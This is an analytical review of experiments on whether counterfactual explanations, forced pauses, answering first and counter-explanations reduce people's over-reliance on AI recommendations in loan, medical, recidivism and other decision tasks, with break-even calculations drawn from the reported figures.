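In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared points and regions with 252 people who played the part of rejected loan applicants. Each person saw either points or regions, presented as numbers, sentences or a diagram. They answered 12 questions about which changes would win approval, whether the system would approve a new application, and which feature was closest to causing a rejection.

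People who saw regions answered 9.24 of the 12 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw points. Using diagrams instead of sentences made no clear difference to understanding, though people with diagrams finished about two minutes faster. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) also found an advantage for ranges when people estimated house prices.

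Participants' descriptions of their reasoning help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 judged applications by how close they were to the point. This is unreliable, because a balance of $29,900 is close to $30,000 but still leads to a rejection. Of the 127 who saw regions, only 14 reasoned this way, and 59 checked whether the values fell inside the ranges. Regions contain more information about where the system's decision changes, so some of their advantage on these questions was to be expected.

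People who saw regions also trusted the system's decisions more. As in the studies by Le and colleagues, the questions tested whether people could predict the system's behaviour, so someone could answer all 12 correctly and still accept every bad decision the system made.

When VanNostrand and colleagues asked participants whether the explanations were clear, 69 of the 252 expressed confusion about why the system required particular values. Some suggestions seemed illogical to them, such as requesting a larger loan to get approval. A bank might have a sensible reason for this, since very small loans may not be profitable, but the system might also have learned a bad rule, and the counterfactual doesn't show which is the case.

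## Whether counterfactuals reduce acceptance of wrong advice

A loan officer who reads "Reject, 91% confident" sees nothing that prompts them to consider approving the loan. A counterfactual explanation, such as "If the account balance had been $30,000, the system would have approved the loan", could change this because the officer has to imagine an approval to understand it. The officer might then check the balance, or ask whether $5,000 in savings should decide the matter, and overrule the rejection if it looks unfounded.

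If people anchor because they mostly recall facts that fit the answer they saw, a counterfactual should help by bringing the other answer to mind. But it also gives a reason for the rejection, so it could equally make the officer more comfortable with that decision.

If counterfactuals help people check the AI's advice, acceptance should fall much more for wrong recommendations than for right ones. If it falls equally for both, people have become more cautious but no better at finding errors. This caution improves decisions only when the AI is often wrong.

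### The stroke rehabilitation experiment

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) describes the best-known test. Seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no experience in it watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. Both groups assessed how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk.

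Every participant used a two-step workflow to assess eight videos in each of two conditions. One condition included a feature attribution, a chart of the three measurements that weighed most in the AI's assessment. The other added written counterfactuals to the same chart. In one example, the AI would have changed its rating from full to limited range of motion if the patient's maximum shoulder abduction had been 0.65 and the range of elbow flexion 0.19. Lee and Chew chose the videos so that the AI was wrong on five of every eight.

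Participants always saw a feature attribution with the AI's answer, and neither condition showed a confidence score. The experiment therefore measures what counterfactuals add to feature attributions, but it can't show whether they work better than a confidence score alone.

The paper's headline result is that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure is 29 out of 136 decisions, and it is the net gain in right decisions across all the videos, including those where the AI was right. These are the changes behind it when participants had counterfactuals as well as the chart:

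| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Net gain in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay users | 28 fewer of 50 | 4 more of 30 | 24 of 80 |
| Therapists | 11 fewer of 35 | 6 more of 21 | 5 of 56 |
| Everyone | 39 fewer of 85 | 10 more of 51 | 29 of 136 |

Acceptance of wrong outputs fell by 39 out of 85, or 46 percentage points. By these counts, over-reliance fell by much more than 21%, but under-reliance rose by 20 points.

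Among lay users, acceptance fell by 56 percentage points for wrong outputs and 13 for right ones, which is what better checking would produce. Among therapists, it fell by 31 points for wrong outputs and 29 for right ones, so they seem to have rejected more outputs of both kinds. The therapists' figures are uncertain, though, because they saw only 21 right outputs in each condition. Two decisions either way would change the 29-point drop to 19 or 38.

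### How often the AI must be wrong

An AI that is wrong on five of eight cases gives caution an unusual advantage. To see what the same behaviour would do with a better system, let *e* be the share of cases on which the AI is wrong. If the rates in the table held, adding counterfactuals would change lay users' accuracy by:

0.56 × *e* − 0.133 × (1 − *e*)

The first term is the gain from accepting fewer wrong outputs (28/50), and the second is the loss from rejecting more right ones (4/30). They cancel when *e* is about 19%. For therapists, the rates are 11/35 and 6/21, and the terms cancel when *e* is about 48%.

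| AI's error rate | Change in lay users' accuracy | Change in therapists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 points | −23 points |
| 25% | +4 points | −14 points |
| 62.5% (as in the experiment) | +30 points | +9 points |

This calculation uses a small sample and should not guide a design decision by itself. If lay users had rejected two additional correct outputs instead of four, their break-even point would be 11%, and if they had rejected eight, it would be 32%. People would probably also behave differently with a more accurate AI, since they would have fewer reasons to doubt it. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one would accept a different trade-off.

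Even so, the calculation shows why the 21% can't be carried over to another system. Lee and Chew's network had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. If these scores are roughly its accuracy, the network would err on about 7% of range-of-motion assessments and 21% of compensation assessments. At lay users' rates, counterfactuals would make the range-of-motion assessments worse and leave the compensation assessments about the same.

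### Doubts about the size of the effect

The counts also don't fit the paper's other results. Participants answered before they saw the AI's output, so Lee and Chew could also measure how much wrong outputs lowered their scores. On these cases, lay users' F1 score fell by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points, respectively.

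So even with counterfactuals, people still did worse with the AI's wrong output than without it. For lay users, counterfactuals reduced the drop in F1 score by only 4 points. If their first answers had been equally good in both conditions, that difference would amount to about 2 decisions out of 50, but the counts give 28. An F1 score isn't a percentage of right answers, so the two figures need not match exactly, but the gap between them is very large.

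Perhaps participants' first answers were already much better in the counterfactual condition, for example because its videos were easier, and most of the 28 decisions have nothing to do with the explanations. Or the counts and the F1 scores may have been calculated differently, in ways the paper doesn't describe. If the true gain were 2 decisions in 50, and lay users still rejected 4 more correct outputs in 30, their break-even error rate would be 77% instead of 19%.

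Participants took 75 seconds over each decision with counterfactuals and 57 without. They may have spent the extra time checking the AI's answer more carefully, or simply reading the additional text.

They trusted the system much less with counterfactuals, rating it 45.20 out of 100, compared with 73.78 when they saw the chart alone. Lee and Chew see this as a sign of better calibrated trust, because the AI was right only 37.5% of the time. But when an AI is usually wrong, anything that lowers trust will look like better calibration. If people gave the same two ratings to an AI that was right 80% of the time, the higher rating would be closer to its actual accuracy.

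The lower rating may also mean that participants trusted the system less because they couldn't follow the explanations, without having found anything wrong with it. They found the version with counterfactuals less useful, more effortful and more frustrating, and one therapist said that explanations in text could be more confusing. Still, preferences between the two versions were evenly split, and one therapist valued the counterfactuals as a second view of the case.

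### Adding counterfactuals to a risk score

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) came closer to testing the loan officer's question of whether a score with a counterfactual is better than a score alone. They recruited 559 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read about 30 defendants from real US court data and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial.

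One group saw only the defendant's details. The others also saw a model's risk score, either alone or with one of four explanations. Two of the explanations were feature attributions, one listing all the features and the other only the most influential ones. The other two were counterfactuals, each showing three altered profiles that would have moved the defendant across the line between high risk and low or medium risk. The "diverse" version could change any of the model's six inputs, while the "selective" version could change only age, prior convictions and the degree of the charge.

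A risk score combines the answer and its certainty in one number, whereas a confidence score, such as 91%, accompanies a separate answer. A risk score of 9 means the defendant will probably reoffend, a 1 means probably not, and a 5 means the prediction is uncertain. Participants received no recommendation to accept or reject, so Ibrahim and colleagues measured how close people's own estimates came to what happened.

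Their prediction score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The model scored 0.80, and the published figures imply about 0.71 for people who worked without it. The "gain" is the share of the distance between those two numbers that a group covered:

| What people saw with the defendant's details | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Risk score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
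| Risk score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Risk score and full feature attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Risk score and selective feature attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |

None of the explanations improved on the risk score alone, and the two counterfactual groups covered less of the distance than the group given no explanation. Every group did worse than the model, so participants would have done best to copy it, as would the hypothetical loan officer whose system was more accurate than they were.

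Ibrahim and colleagues also measured influence, which is how far a person's estimate moved from the average estimate of people without the model towards the model's estimate. If people without the model estimate 40% on average and the model predicts 70%, someone who estimates 55% has an influence score of 0.5. In all five groups, the model had more influence on participants for whom it was more accurate. This was true even of the group that saw only the risk score, so the adjustment didn't depend on an explanation. The paper doesn't report the average influence in each group, so it is unclear whether counterfactuals made people follow the model less.

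One result favours counterfactuals: for defendants the model had misclassified, people who saw diverse counterfactuals with the risk score made better estimates than people who saw the score alone. No other type of explanation had a detectable effect in these cases. This result comes closest to the evidence the loan officer needs because it compares lay users' judgments with and without counterfactuals when the model's output is wrong.

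This evidence is weak, however, because the paper reports only that the p-value was below 0.05 and gives no effect size. Also, if four explanations are each compared with the score alone and none of them works, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 19%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

Participants can also do better than the model on its errors without recognising any of them, if they always give estimates closer to 50% than the model's. Suppose the model puts a defendant's risk at 80% and a participant says 60%. If the defendant does not reoffend, the participant's squared error is 0.36 and the model's is 0.64. If the defendant does reoffend, the participant's is 0.16 and the model's is 0.04. But if the 80% is calibrated, defendants with that score reoffend four times out of five, so saying 60% makes the average squared error worse by 0.04. Participants with diverse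 counterfactuals did better on the model's errors and slightly worse overall, which is what this habit would produce.

Participants' comments suggest that at least a few used the counterfactuals for more than this. One noticed that the model would have given a lower score if the defendant had *more* juvenile misdemeanour charges. This is how the mechanism should work, because a person needs no training in criminal justice to find that rule suspicious. Another participant usually lowered the estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which the model's score would have dropped. This is also sensible, since a counterfactual that needs only a small change suggests the model's decision was close.

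Other participants got little from the counterfactuals. One started to ignore them because some involved very large numbers of convictions or extreme differences in age. Another objected that they described how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why it had decided as it did.

People may also have changed the model's scores for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In every group, participants reduced the scores more for black defendants than for white ones, and one participant wrote that they did this because they expected the algorithm to be racist. The difference was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale when participants saw only the risk score, and 0.59 when they saw diverse counterfactuals. Perhaps the counterfactuals made people more willing to overrule the model in general, and they then did so where they already had doubts.

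### Confident loan recommendations

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used a task very similar to the loan officer's. Its 288 participants, most with little or no experience of lending, accepted or rejected loan applications described by 11 facts. They practised on eight applications with the correct answers shown, then decided eight more without feedback.

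One group worked without an AI. A second group saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence score and its stated overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups also saw an explanation, which for one of them was a set of three counterfactuals. Everyone who had the AI saw its recommendation from the start, as the loan officer does. The AI was right on only five of the eight test applications (62.5%), below the stated 83%.

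The confidence scores ran from 0 to 100, and the low ones fell between 9 and 43. A lay user could easily have misread "9%" to mean that the AI was probably wrong, just as they could have misread the margins that Le and colleagues displayed.

High confidence multiplied the odds that a participant would agree with the AI by about 3.4. This is how often people accepted each of the eight recommendations (the percentages match the 240 participants who had an AI):

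| Recommendation | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.4%, 85.4% | 71.2%, 56.2%, 44.2% |
| Wrong | 85.4%, 72.9% | 72.1% |

When the AI's confidence was high, people accepted 88% of right recommendations and 79% of wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. When it was low, they rejected right recommendations 43% of the time and the only wrong one 28% of the time, though a single application can't support much of a conclusion. Overall, they decided correctly about 52% of the time, compared with the 62.5% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation.

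Counterfactuals may have improved accuracy in Cau and Spano's study, but the effect was not statistically significant. They had set a significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and the p-value for counterfactuals was 0.0149. The published version, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…*, adds that pairwise comparisons between groups found no significant differences in accuracy.

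The effect of counterfactuals when the AI was wrong is harder to establish. Cau and Spano say that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct recommendations but sometimes lowered accuracy when the AI was correct. These claims contradict each other, because following a correct recommendation is the accurate decision.

The coefficients from their follow-up analysis suggest a different reading. In the model of accuracy, counterfactuals have an effect of +0.87 in log-odds, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI is right. If the coefficients are labelled correctly, the +0.87 applies when the AI is wrong, so the odds of a correct decision in those cases were about 2.4 times as high with counterfactuals. Because there were only two possible answers, a correct decision in those cases meant rejecting the AI's recommendation. When the AI was right, the two numbers nearly cancel, leaving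 an effect of +0.03. On this reading, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance and barely changed the acceptance of correct advice.

This is consistent with the separate model of reliance, in which counterfactuals raised agreement with right recommendations relative to wrong ones by 0.98 in log-odds. The accuracy figures imply a difference of about 0.90. If people would otherwise accept 77% of wrong recommendations, the average in the table, an effect of this size would lower that to about 58%.

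That would count in favor of counterfactuals and match the pattern that better checking should produce. But the analysis was exploratory, and the adjustment for right recommendations had a p-value of 0.0133, again above the study's threshold. The paper also describes the group without an AI as its baseline. If the coefficients compare counterfactuals with that group, they don't measure what counterfactuals add to a confidence score. They would also imply, surprisingly, that people who saw wrong recommendations with counterfactuals did better than people who saw no recommendation. A table of how often each group accepted the three wrong recommendations would resolve this, but the published figures combine all the groups.

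Cau and Spano found no sign that any explanation changed how the AI's confidence affected reliance. Each group had only 48 people, so the study could have missed a moderate change, but its results don't suggest that counterfactuals weaken the influence of a high confidence score.

Participants also rated the counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions. Of the 12 participants whose comments the paper counts, six found the counterfactuals helpful and six found them unclear or hard to trust.

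Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, later reanalysed the loan data together with data from an experiment on screening job candidates. They excluded participants who had seen counterfactuals, so the study provides no evidence about whether counterfactuals help. It does show that the effect of high confidence extends beyond loans. When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8 across the two tasks. Showing a feature attribution instead of a more general description of how the model works multiplied those odds by about 1.5, with little difference between high and low confidence.

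On the 133 decisions where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, feature attributions seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and increase it among those who do. Cau and Spano suggest that the second group engaged more with the explanation and ended up rationalising the AI's mistake. The same could happen with a counterfactual, since a thoughtful loan officer may find a good reason why $5,000 should matter. But this result is only just significant (p = 0.041). The over-reliance rates in the paper's text, from 11% to 28%, are also far below the 62% to 81% that its regression table implies for the job task, so at most the direction of the effect is usable.

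### When counterfactuals increase reliance

Counterfactuals can also make people rely on an AI more. In the house price experiment by Röber and colleagues, 236 people worked through 40 houses with no explanation, feature attributions, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. They then saw 30 more houses and chose whether to estimate each price themselves or let the AI do it. They lost points for inaccurate estimates, whether they or the AI made them, and more points improved their chance of winning a gift card.

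People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. Those who had seen point counterfactuals or feature attributions did not differ significantly from the no-explanation group. This doesn't establish that intervals increased reliance more than points did, because the reported tests compare each type of explanation only with no explanation.

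The researchers hid three of the ten features for half of the 30 houses, and the effect of the intervals disappeared for those houses. All the groups chose the AI for most of them, at similar rates, presumably because participants felt less able to estimate a price themselves.

This experiment can't show whether the extra reliance was a mistake. Participants who relied on the AI let it make the whole estimate, so they had no wrong recommendation to catch, and the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy. Participants' own estimates tended to be further from the true price than the AI's, so relying on it more probably improved accuracy.

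The result is still relevant to whether counterfactuals make people more critical. Participants who saw the intervals had learned something about how the AI worked, and this made them more willing to let it decide. Better understanding came with more trust, as it did with the regions that VanNostrand and colleagues tested, perhaps because a clear explanation of a mostly reliable system reassures people.

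### Why the results differ

The AI's error rate probably explains part of the disagreement. A display that makes people accept less advice, right or wrong, will look helpful when the AI is usually wrong, and one that makes them accept more will look helpful when the AI is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates this, although it did not test counterfactuals. Participants who saw only the AI's overall advice accepted 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice. Those who also saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of data accepted more of both, at 77.4% and 64.6%.

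In that experiment, appropriate reliance (the share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice) rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. This rise depended on the AI being right 75% of the time. If the AI had been wrong in five of every eight cases, as in Lee and Chew's study, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered the share by about 2 points. The richer screen would then have appeared harmful, although participants were no better or worse at telling good advice from bad.

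Lee and Chew reported acceptance separately for right and wrong outputs, which makes the break-even calculation possible. Ibrahim and colleagues reported an effect on the model's errors but did not give the size of that effect. Cau and Spano gave rates for each application but not for each explanation.

The measured benefit of counterfactuals also depends on what they are compared with. Lee and Chew compared counterfactuals plus a feature attribution with the attribution alone, and they cite earlier work in which attributions increased over-reliance. Suppose an attribution raises acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 70%, and a counterfactual brings it back to 50%. An experiment like theirs would measure a fall of 20 percentage points, but adding both explanations to a bare recommendation would not reduce acceptance of wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues compared counterfactuals with a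 score alone and found no overall benefit.

The tasks also differed in when participants saw the AI's recommendation. Lee and Chew's participants had already committed to an answer, so the AI had to change their minds, and the role of a counterfactual was to help them defend that answer. Cau and Spano's participants saw the recommendation before they had decided anything, so a counterfactual had to make them consider an answer they may never have thought of. A counterfactual on the loan officer's screen would have to do the same, which may be harder than helping people defend an answer they already have.

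People may benefit from a counterfactual only if they can judge the feature it names. The participant who objected to the juvenile charges could see that the rule made no sense. A student who reads that elbow flexion would have to be 0.19 can't judge that number without knowing how the system measures flexion. Cau and Spano cite an experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, in which feature attributions met more of the researchers' criteria for a good explanation when people had some knowledge of the field. Something similar may be true of counterfactuals.

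Lee and Chew's counts seem to contradict this, since the students improved far more than the therapists, who know how a healthy elbow moves. The students may have rewatched the video and looked at the joint mentioned in the text, which requires no expertise. They also had more room to improve because they were more easily misled initially. Or their improvement may be largely an artefact of whatever makes the counts differ from the F1 scores.

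None of these experiments varied whether people could judge the named feature, though doing so would be easy. Two groups of new loan officers could see the same wrong rejection at 91% confidence. One group would read that the system would have approved the loan if the balance had been $30,000, with the bank statement attached. The other would read that it would have approved the loan if an internal "stability index" had been 0.62 instead of 0.55. If both groups overrode the system equally often, the counterfactual would be acting as a general warning, and a sentence telling officers to be careful might work as well.

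## Other ways to prompt checking of a confident recommendation

Researchers have tested making people pause, having them answer first, showing them opposing arguments and asking about their own reasoning. Unlike frequency formats, which change how people read the score, these methods try to change whether people check at all. No study seems to have compared a counterfactual explanation with a simple pause. Such a study could tell some loan officers that a $30,000 balance would have led to approval, and make others wait 30 seconds before deciding. If both groups caught the same number of wrong rejections, the content of the counterfactual would have no benefit beyond the interruption.

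### Making people stop

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a time-out before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea from medicine to AI advice. They suspected that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general view of when to follow the AI.

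Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In two designs, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In three forcing designs, the same suggestion and explanation appeared only after participants clicked a button, gave their own answer or waited 30 seconds. These are the results for the ingredient to remove:

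| | AI wrong: followed it | AI wrong: chose correctly | All meals: chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs gave people no new information about the meal, so interruption can reduce over-reliance without extra content. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy also hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants apparently avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also rejected some of its correct advice.

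The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment can't show whether waiting, clicking or answering first works best. Displaying the AI's confidence made no detectable difference either.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, but that depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people got both the ingredient and its replacement right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it, while the others went from 3% to 6%. For the ingredient alone, both groups gained about equally, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% for the others.

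People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, one interviewee expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such designs, but most users to abandon them in routine work. A bank could require its loan officers to wait, but that wouldn't ensure they used the time to think.

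### Answering before seeing the advice

A common form of cognitive forcing requires users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Lee and Chew's stroke experiment did this both with and without counterfactuals. Recent tests have weakened the case that it reduces over-reliance.

In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the 15 students. About half the participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and the rest saw it immediately. Those who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong prediction. For example, if those who saw the prediction immediately accepted 50% of the wrong ones, those who answered first would accept about 61%.

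The increase appeared with and without explanations, and self-rated knowledge of the field had no detectable effect on reliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's recommendation. However, participants received no bonus for accuracy, and they all saw the same four errors.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In an experiment with 80 people, participants could request its advice, and did so for 27% of the pairs. When they didn't ask, they did better than with automatic advice on pairs the AI got wrong, but worse on pairs it got right. When they did ask, they were more likely to follow the advice. Overall accuracy was about the same with both designs.

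In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a percentage for how similar the faces were. People who asked for this number followed the AI less often, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think people request advice when they are unsure and the percentage when they already doubt the advice. If so, a confidence score shown only on request would mainly reach people who were already sceptical.

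In the last experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Over-reliance fell from 2.1% to 0.9% of all decisions by the study's count, which excludes cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and so got no warning. With those cases included, people's final answers matched 38% of the AI's errors, compared with 28% when they saw its advice from the start. They also rejected slightly fewer correct predictions (4% compared with 6%), so accuracy was similar, at 93.2% and 92.3%.

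Participants were good at judging the advice once they saw it. The published figures imply that, when they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 59% of the time when the AI was right and only 16% when it was wrong. In the diabetes meal experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra, people followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. Faces may be easier to judge because anyone can look at them again and compare features.

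A warning that appears only when the person and the AI disagree can't catch a mistake they share. An explanation that is always shown could, but people may not read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that participants made their final decision within five seconds of seeing the AI's output in 45% of cases, and that they took about 46% less time when the AI agreed with them. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In all of those trials, the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer. A loan officer who already favours rejection may likewise skip a counterfactual printed under "Reject".

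### Reasons the recommendation may be wrong

A *counter-explanation* gives reasons to doubt the recommendation. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether such reasons work better when they appear only while the user's trust is high.

Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Both groups answered first, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score before making a final decision. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

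These figures come from only 20 doctors and don't show that trust caused the errors. Doctors who were worse at diagnosis may have trusted the AI more and been less able to spot its mistakes.

The experiment on counter-explanations gives better evidence because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. One group saw counter-explanations only when their last trust rating was above 8. At those moments, over-reliance was 10–23% lower than in a group that never saw them, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates fell by 19–36%, so people don't seem to have rejected more correct advice as a result.

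That is surprising for a text that argues against the recommendation. The wording may explain it, since the language model that wrote the texts had instructions not to reject the AI's answer completely. In one example, the text first supports a diagnosis of bronchitis and then raises another possibility, so readers got reasons on both sides.

A third group saw counter-explanations every time and benefited less. When the AI was overconfident, high-trust people in this group did worse than people who saw no counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people read these texts less closely when they always appear. Counterfactuals shown on every loan application could lose their effect in the same way.

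The study also tested a pause without any new content. On the science questions, making people with high trust wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. This supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from the interruption itself, but the study did not directly compare the pause with counter-explanations.

The content of a counterargument may matter more when it reflects real uncertainty in the system. In another experiment, a language model answered each question ten times. If the user's trust was high and any of the ten responses contained an argument for the other answer, the screen showed that argument. Over-reliance at high trust was 42%, compared with 56% in a group without this display. Unlike a doubt written for every answer, such an argument is available only when the model's answers differ.

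A bank would struggle to copy the timing. The system relied on trust ratings that people gave after every case, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from behaviour worked poorly. The loan officer also wouldn't learn the correct answer after each application.

### Starting from the user's own reasoning

A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason the AI chose one answer rather than another. It keeps the facts of the case fixed and compares two answers, while a counterfactual changes the facts to get a different answer. When there are only two possible answers, as on the loan officer's screen, the two kinds of explanation are hard to tell apart.

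Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, used a model of typical human answers to predict a user's likely choice, then explained only the points on which that choice differed from the AI's. In a 628-person experiment on recommending exercise, these explanations improved participants' ability to decide without the AI more than ordinary explanations did, and did not reduce their accuracy while using it.

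To test whether the content of the contrast mattered, the study showed one group explanations in the same format that compared the AI's choice with a random alternative. This group learned less than people who saw the predicted alternative, though the difference was only marginally significant. Another group answered first and then saw the AI's choice contrasted with their own answer. They learned no more than people who saw the predicted alternative, and felt less competent and less in control.

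The main results concern skill and accuracy, and the study measured learning only over a short period. Still, better skill could eventually reduce over-reliance, because people who can judge a case themselves are more likely to notice the AI's errors.

The AI-Assisted Critical Thinking system in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) applies counterfactuals to the user's argument. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve an application because of the applicant's salary. The system calculates its confidence in approval from the salary alone, say 70%. It then adds the balance, and its confidence drops to 55%. Because the change exceeds a set threshold (4 percentage points in the study), the system asks how considering the balance would change the officer's own confidence. It shows its estimate and what similar cases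 in its training data suggest only after the officer answers, and it never shows its own recommendation.

In the study, 402 people classified house prices as low, medium or high. Those who used the system agreed with the AI on 54% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 67% among people who saw a recommendation with a confidence score and feature attributions. But they also disagreed with the AI on 28% of the cases it got right, compared with 20% in the other group.

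The AI was right 80% of the time, so these rates mean that for every 100 cases, people shared about 3 fewer of its errors and 6 fewer of its correct answers. With only two possible answers, a trade like this would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than 38% of the time. The study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

Hiding the recommendation could explain some of the fall in over-reliance, but it probably doesn't explain all of the change in behaviour. Another group also saw no recommendation, but was shown evidence for and against each price class. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, compared with 24% for users of the critical thinking system.

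Over-reliance fell among people who knew something about the housing market, had a degree or were very familiar with AI. People who knew little about the market over-relied about equally with every kind of AI support. These subgroup comparisons relied on self-reports and need repeating, but they suggest that the system may not help the users who most need it. The system was also demanding, and 75 of the 102 users who compared it with a plain recommendation preferred the recommendation.

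### When checking is worth the effort

| Method | What the user sees | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs, Buçinca and colleagues | Usual advice after a wait, a click or a first answer | 64% → 48% | Apparently more |
| First answer required, Spillner and colleagues | Usual advice after a first answer | Odds 1.6 times as high | No separate figure |
| Advice only on disagreement, Kokje and colleagues | Nothing unless the first answer differs | 28% → 38% | 6% → 4% |
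| Counter-explanations at high trust, Srinivasan and Thomason | Reasons for doubt | 10–23% lower | Apparently no more |
| Critical thinking system, Tian and colleagues | Questions about one's own reasons | 67% → 54% | 20% → 28% |

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people check a recommendation when the benefit of checking outweighs the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, which could account for mixed results like these.

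In a study of 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. In some conditions, the AI highlighted its path, which ran through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. The highlights reduced over-reliance on large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand. They made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected them to help on the medium ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that written turn-by-turn directions didn't help at any size, while a path that changed colour at the wall helped most. Over-reliance also fell when correct answers paid more.

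The argument can be put in a simple formula. A person should check if

*q* × *d* × *V* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, as the person sees it, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *V* is the value of avoiding the error, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a wrong rejection would cost the loan officer an hour of extra work later. If the officer takes the score at face value, this is the most time that checking is worth:

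| Score on screen | Officer who would spot 80% of errors | Officer who would spot 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 91% | 4.3 minutes | 32 seconds |

A high score and a lack of knowledge both make checking less worthwhile, so the new officer has little reason to try. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat cognitive forcing as a change in what people give up by checking. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses no time by thinking during the wait. But waiting doesn't help an officer who lacks the knowledge to recognise a bad rejection. Participants in the meal experiment had more relevant knowledge, since people working without the AI identified the right ingredient in about half of the meals the AI got wrong.

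The account does not easily explain the two-step results. People who have just worked through a case should find the AI's answer easier to check, yet over-reliance rose in two of the experiments, perhaps because people felt they had already done the work. The account could explain almost any result this way if researchers inferred the effort of checking afterwards, so it helps that Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much pay people would give up for different kinds of AI help. People gave up more for help with harder mazes and for explanations that were easier to follow.

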